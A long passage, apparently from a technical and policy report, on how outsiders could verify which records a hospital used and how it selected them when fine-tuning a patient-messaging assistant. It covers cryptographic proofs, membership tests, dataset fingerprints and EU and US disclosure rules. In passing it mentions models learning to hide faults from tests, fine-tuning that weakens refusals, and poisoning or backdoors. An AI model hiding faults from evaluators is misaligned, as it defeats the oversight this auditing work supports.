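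For the last reason, and because the model's size affects the results, the hospital should repeat the most important tests on the full-sized assistant before releasing it, using real messages where patients have agreed to this.

Repeating the cycle also makes the test less reliable. Chen and colleagues warn that developers who keep correcting a model after it fails a test can fit the model to the test, or even teach it to hide the fault. Reselecting data carries a similar risk. A team that tries eight subsets and keeps the one that passes has used its 500 test messages as a second validation set, so it needs unused messages for the final check.

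## Proving to an outsider which data was used

The hospital wrote its own selection manifest, so an outsider has only the hospital's word that it is true. Even with matching hashes and an outside timestamp, the hospital could have hashed one set of 10,000 records and trained on another, or trained on the listed records plus 500 more.

An outsider might want proof of three separate claims:

1. The hospital trained the model on these 10,000 records.
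2. It did not fine-tune the model on any others.
3. The stated selector chose the records from the stated pool, using the 60 messages on file.

A supplier that expects payment for each record needs to know whether the hospital used the records it listed. A patient who withdrew a message wants to know that the hospital used no unlisted records. Someone worried about a skewed validation set needs proof of how the records were selected. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. If staff had picked the 10,000 records by hand and trained on nothing else, the hospital could prove the first two claims while falsely saying that the selector chose the records.

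Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) drew a similar distinction in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which proposed a public trust to license training data. They also wanted proof that the model a developer deploys is the one the trust has checked. A company that rents out computing power could compare the hashes of the two models and refuse to run a substitute. Chan and colleagues see little a verifier can do if the developer uses its own machines and nobody else holds the final model. Every method that follows has this gap unless the outsider can identify the model patients are using.

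### Re-running pieces of the training

In proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, a developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Since checking every pair would repeat the whole training run, Jia and colleagues suggested checking the pairs between which the model changed most. Chan and colleagues point out that no method of choosing the pairs came with a formal security guarantee, and other researchers found ways to fool the original scheme.

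The match is never exact, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. The verifier therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the model moved:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)}$$

Here W_{i−1} and W_i are the saved checkpoints, Ŵ_i is the verifier's own result, and the double bars denote the distance between two sets of parameters. If W_i and Ŵ_i are each about 1 away from W_{i−1} and 0.02 away from each other, the error is 2 per cent. The verifier has to decide in advance how much error to accept.

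In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. Proof of learning guards only against cheating that takes less computation than honest training. Choi and colleagues wanted to catch a developer willing to use more computation than that to hide a dataset.

The first defence ties the training run to the data. The developer hashes every example, then hashes those hashes together with a number of its own choice. The result is the random seed, which fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one comma in one example produces a different order, so after training the developer has no practical way to invent a second dataset that would fit the same checkpoints. In fine-tuning, most of the starting parameters come from an existing model, so the seed would fix only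 the order of the examples and the starting values of any adapter.

Their second defence relies on a model briefly overfitting to data it has just trained on. The verifier compares the loss on examples from one stretch of training with the loss on held-out examples. The gap should widen at the checkpoint right after that stretch. This check exposes a developer who joins two training runs, invents checkpoints by averaging real ones, or skips some of the data it claims to have used. The researchers saw the effect in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and in Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters.

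These tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training when the verifier examined 1 per cent of the examples. Re-running any suspicious stretch of training takes additional computing.

Undeclared data is the main weakness, because a verifier cannot test for memorisation of examples it has never seen. Re-running part of the training can catch additions. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent more data, from a collection of computer code, to one of 18 stretches of training, and the mismatch was detectable. But the verifier has to re-run the right stretch, and the researchers concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected. They therefore do not claim to detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

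The hospital's training run is short enough to avoid this problem. With 10,000 records, 128 records per step and four passes through the data, it would take about 310 steps. A verifier could re-run all of them, one stretch at a time, in hours. The verifier would then miss only an addition whose effect was too small to distinguish from the processors' random differences.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the verifier needs the training data, the code and the model. The hospital would have to hand over 10,000 health records from eight competing suppliers. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

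### Recording every step as it happens

In September, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, described a system that moves most of the checking to the developer's own machines. A sealed program runs beside the training code and writes a certificate:

1. Before each training step, it records fingerprints of the model, the training algorithm's internal state and the batch of data.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new model and state.
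3. It computes a random-looking number from those entries to decide whether to check this step.
4. If so, it repeats the step and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the one before.

The program chooses which steps to check after recording the fingerprints, so the developer cannot cheat only on unchecked steps. To compute the fingerprints quickly, the program multiplies the model's parameters by a fixed random table and hashes the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that changing a few parameters would almost certainly alter this fingerprint. They also tried to train a model towards new behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the system detected every meaningful change.

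The certificate can also provide evidence that certain data was *not* used. The program stores hashes of every short run of words in each batch, so a supplier that had withdrawn a record could hash its text and search the certificate for matches. If there were none, the record was in none of the declared batches, and anyone who had used an undeclared batch would risk being exposed by the repeated steps. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests cannot provide this evidence.

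The search finds only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase of the withdrawn record. It may also compromise privacy, since anyone who guesses a sentence from a patient's message might be able to confirm that it was in the training data. The hospital should therefore restrict who can search the certificate.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When the largest was trained on two graphics processors, certification added at most 19 per cent to the training time and 11 per cent to the memory. The outsider can check the certificate on an ordinary processor without training anything. Checking 1 per cent of steps caught almost all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

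Those attacks were spread evenly over long training runs. If a developer cheats on *k* steps and the program checks 1 per cent of them, the chance that it checks none of the dishonest ones is

$$P(\text{escape}) = 0.99^k$$

A hospital that slipped extra records into all 310 steps would escape detection about 4 per cent of the time, rising to 90 per cent if it put them into only ten steps. The run is short enough that the program should check every step, which would roughly double a training time of a few hours.

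The certificate is only as trustworthy as the sealed program, which runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot alter it, copy its secrets or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption, and offer a slower version that relies on cryptographic proof instead. The outsider also has to know about every run. Otherwise, a developer could cheat repeatedly, discard each run that a check caught, and show only the one that passed.

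### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove which data it used for training, a developer first publishes commitments to the data and the final model. A commitment hides its contents but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that the stated training calculation, applied to the committed data and the agreed starting model, produces the committed final model.

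If the proof covers every step, it establishes that the developer used the committed data and nothing else. A supplier would still need to know whether that data included its own records, which a Merkle tree can show. To build the tree, the developer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 14 hashes from the tree, a supplier could confirm that its record was among the 10,000 without seeing the other 9,999.

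These proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover all the arithmetic of training. *zkDL* (2023), a peer-reviewed system, took less than a second to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen (2024), also peer-reviewed, combines the proofs of successive steps so that the final proof does not grow with the length of training. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey since updated, Kaizen is 43 times faster than comparable ways of combining proofs and uses 224 times less memory. It still needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, the hospital's 310 steps would take more than three days, and its language model would be far larger than VGG-11.

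Fine-tuning can be easier to prove than full training, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point. If the hospital trains only a small adapter, most of the model stays fixed and the proof has fewer updates to cover. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with small adapters, and less than a fifth of a second to check the finished proof. The system also ties the proof to a manifest of sources and licences, and can enforce quotas, such as a limit on how many records come from one supplier.

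At those speeds, if the steps were of similar size, the hospital's proof would take one and a half to three hours. But the figures are so much better than Kaizen's that the hospital should wait for someone else to reproduce them. The method also replaces some of the model's arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

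*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof has to know the training procedure, because the proof is about that procedure. A company that treats its training method as a trade secret may therefore object to such a proof even if its data stays hidden.

A developer can avoid most of this computation by proving a fact about the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its model before an auditor chooses some text, then proves the model's loss on that text. The prototype took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, although these times cover only the main operations. The proof does not cover the training run, so it does not show which data the developer used. It could still help a supplier,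 because an unusually low loss on the supplier's own records suggests that the model was trained on them.

Secure hardware is the other way to keep data private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a chip that can hide a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The chip signs a certificate showing which program ran and what it produced. Since the program runs as ordinary code, the hospital doesn't have to turn every calculation into a proof, and the hardware is the main limit on the model's size.

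Akgül and colleagues argue that such hardware cannot by itself settle disputes about which data a developer used. A certificate might identify the training program but not the data it read. The hospital's program would have to hash each record when loading it and include the hashes in the signed output. The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's secret keys.

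### Testing the finished model

A supplier that suspects misuse may get no help from the hospital, and will then have to test the finished assistant for traces of its records. These tests are usually called membership inference. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so a low loss on a record suggests that the record was in the training data.

But a record may also have a low loss because it is simple. For example, in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real consultations from a health website, then applied a standard membership test to those consultations and to others written by ChatGPT. Lower scores were meant to indicate training data. The real consultations averaged 0.028 and the ChatGPT ones −0.017, so the test identified the wrong dataset as training data.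 The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's simpler style, which is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen the text.

A fair test therefore needs comparable records that the developer certainly did not use. In November, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, built such a comparison into a method for testing single documents, whole collections and subsets. They combine several signs of memorisation into one score, using some documents whose status they already know. They then compare each suspect document with *n* known outsiders, meaning documents that were not in the training data:

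$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of outsiders that score at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

With 99 outsiders, a document that scores higher than all of them gets a *p* of 0.01. The results varied greatly between datasets:

| Training data | Model | Training documents found, at 1% false alarms (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,732 medical questions and answers, two passes | Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5 | 0.970 |
| 10,000 artificial texts, ten passes | Pythia 2.8B | 15.2 | 0.848 |
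| Scientific papers, used in pretraining | Pythia 6.9B | 15.6 | 0.755 |

The medical result is encouraging for a supplier of patient records, and much better than the results of simpler methods. One such method, which only compares the model's loss before and after fine-tuning, found 1.5 per cent of the medical training records at the same rate of false alarms.

Suppose a supplier delivers 4,000 records, the hospital uses 320 of them, and the supplier tests them all. At the rates for medical records, the test would flag about 171 of the used records and 37 of the 3,680 rejected ones, so about one accusation in six would be false. At the rates for artificial texts, it would flag 49 used records and 37 rejected ones, so more than two in five accusations would be false.

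Showing that a developer used *something* from a collection is easier than identifying which documents it used. Niu and colleagues tested collections of 30 to 100 documents. When half the documents came from the training data, their collection test flagged every medical collection and at least 96.7 per cent of the artificial ones. In the same collections, their method for identifying individual documents found about three quarters of the medical training records but less than a third of the artificial training texts. When only a tenth of an artificial collection came from the training data, the collection test flagged it in 9 to 26 per cent of cases. The supplier's 320 records are a similarly small share, 8 per cent of the 4,000 it delivered, but a collection of that size gives the test far more documents than Niu and colleagues used.

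The tester needs the probability that the assistant assigns to each word, and access to the model that the hospital started from. Many companies offer neither. The tester also needs some documents whose status is certain. Niu and colleagues suggest getting these from the developer, but an uncooperative developer could refuse to provide them.

The hardest part is finding suitable comparison documents that are known not to have been used in training. Niu and colleagues' guarantees hold only if these documents resemble the unused documents under test. When the researchers included too many long answers in their medical comparison set, the share of false accusations rose above the promised 10 per cent in collections with few training records. Akgül and colleagues cite more sceptical research, which concludes that membership tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out the use of a specific record.

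Automatic selection makes a fair comparison even harder, because the records the hospital's selector kept differ systematically from those it rejected. If a supplier used its rejected records as outsiders, a high score might mean only that a record resembled the hospital's 60 messages. The supplier could avoid this by holding back a random tenth of its records before each delivery, to use later as outsiders from the same source.

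A supplier could also mark its data. Chan and colleagues propose planting secret pairs of prompts and replies, so that a model trained on the data gives the secret reply when someone enters the prompt. They are unsure whether any method can make such marks hard to find, reliable and harmless. A selector may also discard the marked records, and a hospital would have good reason to object to false replies planted in medical data.

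### Looking for a fingerprint of the whole dataset

In August, Huang and colleagues proposed looking for a dataset's style and content, rather than individual records, in the model's replies, which are all their method needs. It starts with blank or very general prompts, because questions about the supplier's subject could lead the model to imitate the supplier's data. It then varies the model's replies to make new prompts, and builds a sample of about 2,000 texts.

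The method checks whether this sample and the owner's dataset both use the same distinctive words unusually often, and whether their texts cover similar meanings in similar proportions. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers report misuse only if the score is above 0.5 even after allowing for sampling error.

The experiments tested three models on two medical datasets and one legal dataset, with about 7,000 records in each training set. Some simulated developers tried to hide their use of the data by paraphrasing it or by using the model trained on it to train a second model. On average, across the range of cut-offs that worked well, the method detected 95.62 per cent of misuse cases and raised false alarms in 4.38 per cent of innocent ones.

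Those rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing how the same datasets scored. They also compared each dataset with only one alternative that had not been used. The test came close to failing in the hardest cases, where the uncertainty range was 0.513 to 0.602 for the lowest-scoring dataset that had been used and 0.462 to 0.526 for the highest-scoring one that had not.

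The method cannot show that a developer used particular records. In one test, the researchers compared the model with records from the same website as the training data that were not used in training, and a match counted as correct. This is useful if the website owns everything it publishes, but it would be unfair if two of the hospital's suppliers had bought records from the same clinic, because the fingerprint of one would also match the other. A supplier that provided 320 of the 10,000 training records might also leave a fingerprint too faint to find. The experiments did not test this, because each model was trained on a single source.

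### Proving that the 60 messages steered the selection

None of the tests on the finished model can identify the validation set, because the assistant never trained on it. A membership test might even mislead an outsider, because the selector chose records that should lower the loss on the 60 messages. The assistant may therefore predict those messages unusually well and appear to have memorised them.

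A proof of the final training run also does not show how the records were selected. Training Witnesses or a zero-knowledge proof could show that the hospital used the 10,000 listed records and no others, but the proof would be the same if a member of staff had picked them by hand. The selected records do not reveal the validation messages either, because different validation sets can lead to the same selection.

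The hospital therefore has to prove the selection as a separate step. The simplest way is to let an auditor repeat part of it:

1. Before the run, the hospital commits to the pool, the 60 messages, the selector's code and its settings.
2. After the run, it commits to the reference checkpoints and to the scores of all 200,000 records.
3. The auditor then chooses records at random, recomputes their scores from the checkpoints and the messages, and compares them with the hospital's.
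4. The auditor sorts the full list of scores and confirms that the top 10,000 are the records in the proof of training.

At the speed that Xia and colleagues reported for LESS, an auditor could recompute the scores of 600 records in less than ten minutes. If the auditor checked 300 selected and 300 rejected records and found no false scores, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that at most about 100 of the 10,000 selected records and 1,900 of the 190,000 rejected ones had false scores. A hospital that wanted to exclude one supplier could therefore hide false scores among the rejected records, so each supplier should be able to name some of its own rejected records for the auditor to check.

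The auditor also has to trust the checkpoints. With LESS, these come from the warm-up run, which needs its own proof of training data. The full chain therefore consists of a proof for the warm-up, a check of the scores, and a proof for the final training, linked by matching hashes.

TACS would make part of this easier. Its reference path comes from a short training run on the validation messages alone, so a proof of training data for that run would show that the 60 messages produced the path. The remaining check is to compare each record's loss at two checkpoints. A hospital that expects outside scrutiny might reasonably prefer TACS, even if LESS gave slightly better results.

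With either selector, the hospital could still cheat by running the selection correctly fifty times, with different random seeds or slightly different messages, and keeping the run that favoured its preferred supplier. Every score would pass the auditor's check. To prevent this, the hospital could take its seed from public random numbers published only after it has committed to its files. It should also register each run in advance and count abandoned runs as failures, as Liu and Sharma require for training.

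The pool can be false too. If the hospital deleted 8,000 awkward records before committing to the pool, every later step could still be correct. The suppliers can guard against this because each knows what it delivered. They could keep hashes of their deliveries and use a Merkle tree to confirm that their records are in the pool, which would take 18 hashes per check for a pool of 200,000. The hospital would need to declare any records it removed for good reasons, such as duplicates.

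A zero-knowledge proof could in principle hide the patients' messages from the auditor as well, but no published system appears to have done this for a targeted selector. LESS would need 800,000 gradients for the hospital's pool. If each took as long to prove as Akgül and colleagues' fastest training step, the proof would take about five months. Combining methods is more realistic. With TACS, the hospital could commit to all the scores, let the auditor pick 300 records, and prove the two losses used to compute each of those records' scores. At the speeds Liang and colleagues reported for their smaller models, those 600 proofs would take seven to ten hours.

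Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, ask a different question, which is whether influence scores are any good. Their test uses scores to predict how a model would behave if a developer trained it on various subsets of the data. The error of a list of scores *a* is

$$\text{mse}(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - \langle a, x \rangle)^2\big]$$

where *x* records which examples are in a subset (+1) or out of it (−1), and *f(x)* is how the model really behaves after training on that subset. A verifier could train a few models and check that the error is small, but this is easy to cheat. A developer that pays suppliers according to influence could halve every score and save half the money. The error might rise from 0.022 to 0.22, and a verifier who did not know that 0.022 was possible might accept it.

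Karchmer and colleagues therefore check how far the scores are from the best possible scores without computing the latter. The verifier asks the developer for the results of many training runs and repeats some of the runs as spot checks. The number of models the verifier has to train depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the dataset. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number.

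This test would suit a supplier who is paid by influence better than an auditor who wants to know whether the hospital ran the stated selector. Halving every score would cheat the suppliers but leave the ranking, and so the selection, unchanged. Because LESS scores are rough estimates, a hospital that ran LESS exactly as stated could still fail.

Even a complete chain of proofs would show only where the training data came from and how the selector chose it. Allen and colleagues make the same point with a weather report. A system can prove that the report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. The hospital's version 1.1 contained six curt replies, which staff rewrote before version 1.2. If the selector had run on version 1.1, the hospital could have given valid proofs of every step of the selection and training even though the assistant had learnt to be curt.

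## What laws and standards require, and who does the checking

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to disclose, let alone prove, which examples guided the selection of its training data. Several laws come close by covering training data in general, and some of them also cover the data developers use to tune or test a model. But most suit datasets that people assembled better than those that a program selected.

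### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on data. Its strictest duties fall on high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit and policing (listed in Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (covered by Annex I). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

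Systems in service before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The 2030 date appears in the official text's paragraph on systems already in service, so a public hospital that launches a new high-risk system in 2029 should not rely on it, although the law firm Cooley lists 2030 as a special deadline for public-sector systems in general.

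The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### What high-risk systems must document

The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* covers training, validation and testing data. Providers must keep track of where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was first collected. They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and act on those they find. They must also identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

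The hospital's 10,000 selected records are clearly training data. If its assistant were high-risk, a well-balanced pool would not be enough, because the model is trained only on the subset. Article 10 lets a provider meet some of the standards through a combination of datasets. However, the model is not trained on the test set, so the hospital would struggle to argue that the test set makes up for the lack of second-language patients in the subset.

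The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, covers selection more directly. The provider must describe the training data's provenance and "how the data was obtained and selected". It must also explain what the system is "designed to optimise for". An honest account of either would have to mention the 60 messages that determined which training records were chosen. But Annex IV doesn't specify how detailed the account must be. A provider might write only "we used an automated relevance filter", and the wording does not expressly require scores, random seeds or a list of rejected records.

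### Is a target validation set "validation data"?

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data used to evaluate the trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before release. The Omnibus did not change these definitions, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in a marked-up copy of the Act.

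There are good reasons to count the hospital's 60 messages as validation data. Choosing what a model learns from is a way of tuning its learning process. The choice also resembles a non-learnable parameter, since it is a list of 200,000 yes-or-no decisions that the hospital fixes before training, as it does the learning rate. The definition gives preventing overfitting only as an example of a purpose, so other purposes can qualify. It would also be strange for the Act to govern a file used to choose one of 20 combinations of settings but not a file used to choose all the training data.

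The argument against is that the word "and", read strictly, requires validation data to be used both to evaluate the trained system and to tune it. The hospital's 60 messages are never used to evaluate the finished assistant, and the specimen record expressly prohibits that use. The selector does measure errors on them, but it uses reference checkpoints rather than the finished assistant.

On this strict reading, the messages would not be training data either. LESS uses their gradients to rank records and never updates the assistant with them. TACS does train an adapter on them, but only to score the pool. The file would then fall outside all three definitions. The result would also be perverse, because the file would count as validation data only if the developer carelessly used it for evaluation as well as selection.

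The first reading seems better because it fits the purpose of Article 10 and avoids that result. No court or official guideline appears to have settled the question. The answer matters most for the quality standards the file must meet. If the 60 messages count as validation data, they must be relevant, representative and largely free of errors. Otherwise, those standards apply only to the subset chosen using them, although the provider must still explain how it selected that subset.

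Until someone settles the point, a provider should describe the file in both places where Annex IV might require it. The AAI Institute's *Data documentation*, a guide for engineers, matches datasheets for training data to one passage of Annex IV and the description of validation and test data to another. A team following the guide literally might describe the 60 messages only alongside the test results, where a reader interested in the training data probably wouldn't look.

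### The public summary for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The provider lists large public datasets and the websites from which it took the most material, describes other sources in general terms, and gives the amount of data in very broad ranges. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

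The summary does not have to include the exact mix of sources. The Commission also protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential business information. A company could therefore use nine examples to select its fine-tuning data and publish a complete summary that doesn't mention them.

Most organisations that fine-tune someone else's model do not have to publish even a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their summary then covers only the data used for the modification, and the Commission expects them to update it every six months if they keep training the model on new data.

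The hospital would fall far below this threshold. If its records average 500 tokens and it trains on them four times, the model processes 20 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. For the same model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the hospital would use about a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. If the selector's warm-up and scoring also counted, the total would be about 0.02 per cent of the original.

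The amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Afdideh and colleagues cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg's objection that some techniques alter a model substantially with hardly any computing. Fine-tuning on selected data can do the same, since 100 harmless-looking examples were enough to weaken a model's refusals. A better selector also needs fewer training examples, so the developer falls even further below the computing threshold.

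### California and Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI for the public to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether they contain personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why.

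The law avoids some of the uncertainty in the European rules because it defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, which probably covers data used to steer selection. A developer that materially changes a system by fine-tuning it must also post documentation, however little computing the fine-tuning took. But the required summary can be so general that "patient messages and model replies, fewer than 1,000 items" might be enough for the hospital's 60 messages, and the law does not require a developer to explain how the messages were used in the selection.

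Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that the law was too vague and that the disclosures would violate the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not make a final decision on whether it is constitutional. No court has set out how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, so a developer that publishes very little can still plausibly claim to have complied.

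Illinois passed SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies building the most advanced models, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to do so. A hospital is not such a developer, and even at a company that is, an auditor would probably examine data selection only if the company treated it as part of managing severe risks. The law could still matter indirectly by creating a profession of AI auditors who know what to ask for.

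### Medical devices

US medical-device regulation already treats tuning data as part of the evidence about a product. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies describe their development data, which includes training and tuning data, separately from their test data. The FDA also discourages calling tuning "validation", because in device law validation means showing that a finished product meets the needs of its intended use.

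The 60 messages would fit under development data. Because they help make the assistant, they cannot also provide independent evidence that it works. The guideline's division is clearer than the EU's, but the guideline is not binding and does not specifically cover automatic selection.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. A hospital or its supplier could use such a plan to cover new versions of the validation set, with limits on how far the selected subset may change without another FDA review. The AI Act similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Annex IV has a place for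 changes that the provider determined in advance.

These rules differ considerably in what they cover:

| Rule | Selected subset | Selection target |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 10 and Annex IV | Yes, for high-risk systems | Disputed as validation data, but relevant to how the provider selected the training data |
| EU public summary | In general terms | No |
| California AB 2013 | In general terms | Probably, in general terms |
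| Illinois SB 315 | Not directly | Not directly |
| FDA draft guideline | Yes, as development data | Probably, as development data |

### Standards

Laws use phrases such as "sufficiently representative", which technical standards are supposed to turn into something a company can check. In Europe this is the job of JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which has been drafting a standard on dataset quality and governance. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers.

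Article 10 has changed during the committee's work. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), written by the convenor of one of the committee's working groups, quotes a version with quality criteria in paragraphs 2 to 5. The Omnibus has since deleted paragraph 5, on using sensitive data to check for bias, and put a broader version in a new Article 4a.

International standards are further along. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, includes a control for documenting how data is acquired and selected. A certified organisation that applied this control would need some record of how its selector worked. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers measuring and managing data quality. But ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the vocabulary, describes validation data as data for comparing candidate models. A dataset used to choose training examples therefore has no obvious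 name, and a standard that adopted this definition could repeat the gap in the AI Act.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Ojewale and colleagues note that it calls for records that support oversight and investigation. In 2025 NIST also began drafting early versions of AI standards for others to develop, including one on documenting datasets and models. Adding a question about whether a dataset has been used to select other data would take little work. If that question became standard, dataset hosting sites might add it to their forms.

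### Who can see what

A law requiring records achieves little unless someone can inspect them. Internal reviewers have the best access because, within the suppliers' terms, they can open the pool, the manifest and any rejected records the hospital has kept. Their weakness is that they work for the organisation they are checking.

Even internal reviewers can struggle to gather the records they need if another company did the fine-tuning. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical health system whose AI assistant drafts visit notes. Its safety team notices delays in following up abnormal test results and wants to know whether the assistant contributed. The team needs the model's version history, its settings and details of its training data, but these are scattered across the supplier's documents, several software tools and old emails.

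Hired auditors see only what their contract allows. A developer that wants a favourable report can provide the selected subset without the rejected records, so the contract should list both. In Europe, many medical devices also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that the manufacturer pays but a government authorises. The AI Act gives these bodies access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems.

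Privacy law can restrict an auditor further. Article 4a allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias if no other data will do. But the organisation must not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. A hospital that relied on this permission might be unable to give a hired auditor its ethnicity labels. It could count the groups itself and hand over the totals, but the auditor would have to trust them. It is unclear whether an auditor working under the hospital's instructions would count as another party.

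Regulators have stronger powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data used to develop a high-risk system. They can see its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not mention data that a developer considered but rejected. An authority could request such data under its general powers, but it cannot inspect records the hospital has already deleted. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents through these national authorities.

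Outside researchers have the least access. The AI Act gives them no general right to inspect a company's data, so they depend on public summaries, voluntary releases and tests of the finished model.

| Reviewer | Candidate pool | Selection manifest | Rejected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Yes, within suppliers' terms | Yes | If the hospital kept them |
| Hired auditors | If the contract allows | If the contract allows | If the contract allows |
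| EU authorities, for high-risk systems | The selected part; the rest is unclear | If it forms part of the documentation | Not mentioned in Article 74 |
| Outside researchers | No | No | No |

### How much developers disclose

Early evidence suggests that few developers had published the public summaries Europe requires. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models since the duty began. Enforcement was still more than six months away, and models from before August 2025 have until August 2027. The count therefore reflects how developers behaved before they could be fined, and doesn't measure compliance since then.

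They also designed 242 checks to score the summaries on qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. This should make it easier to compare companies, but because the checks follow the official template, a summary could do well on all of them without describing how the company selected its fine-tuning data.

Broader measures also show that disclosure is patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 model documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card, a page describing the model. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100, had an average of about 40 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The index changed its questions and the companies it covered, so the fall does not necessarily mean that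 each company disclosed less. None of these studies measured how often developers disclose a selection target, but probably few do, since developers so often leave out basic facts about their data.

### Should selection records be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal duty to keep the selection scores and the list of rejected records is that nobody can recreate them later. Without them, an investigator cannot work out whether the selector favoured a supplier or dropped a group of patients. A developer has little reason to keep them voluntarily, because they may become evidence against it. A careful company could be worse off in a lawsuit than a careless rival with nothing to hand over. A duty that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

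A duty would also add less work than it might seem, because Annex IV already requires providers to describe how they selected their training data, and a program can write most of a selection manifest.

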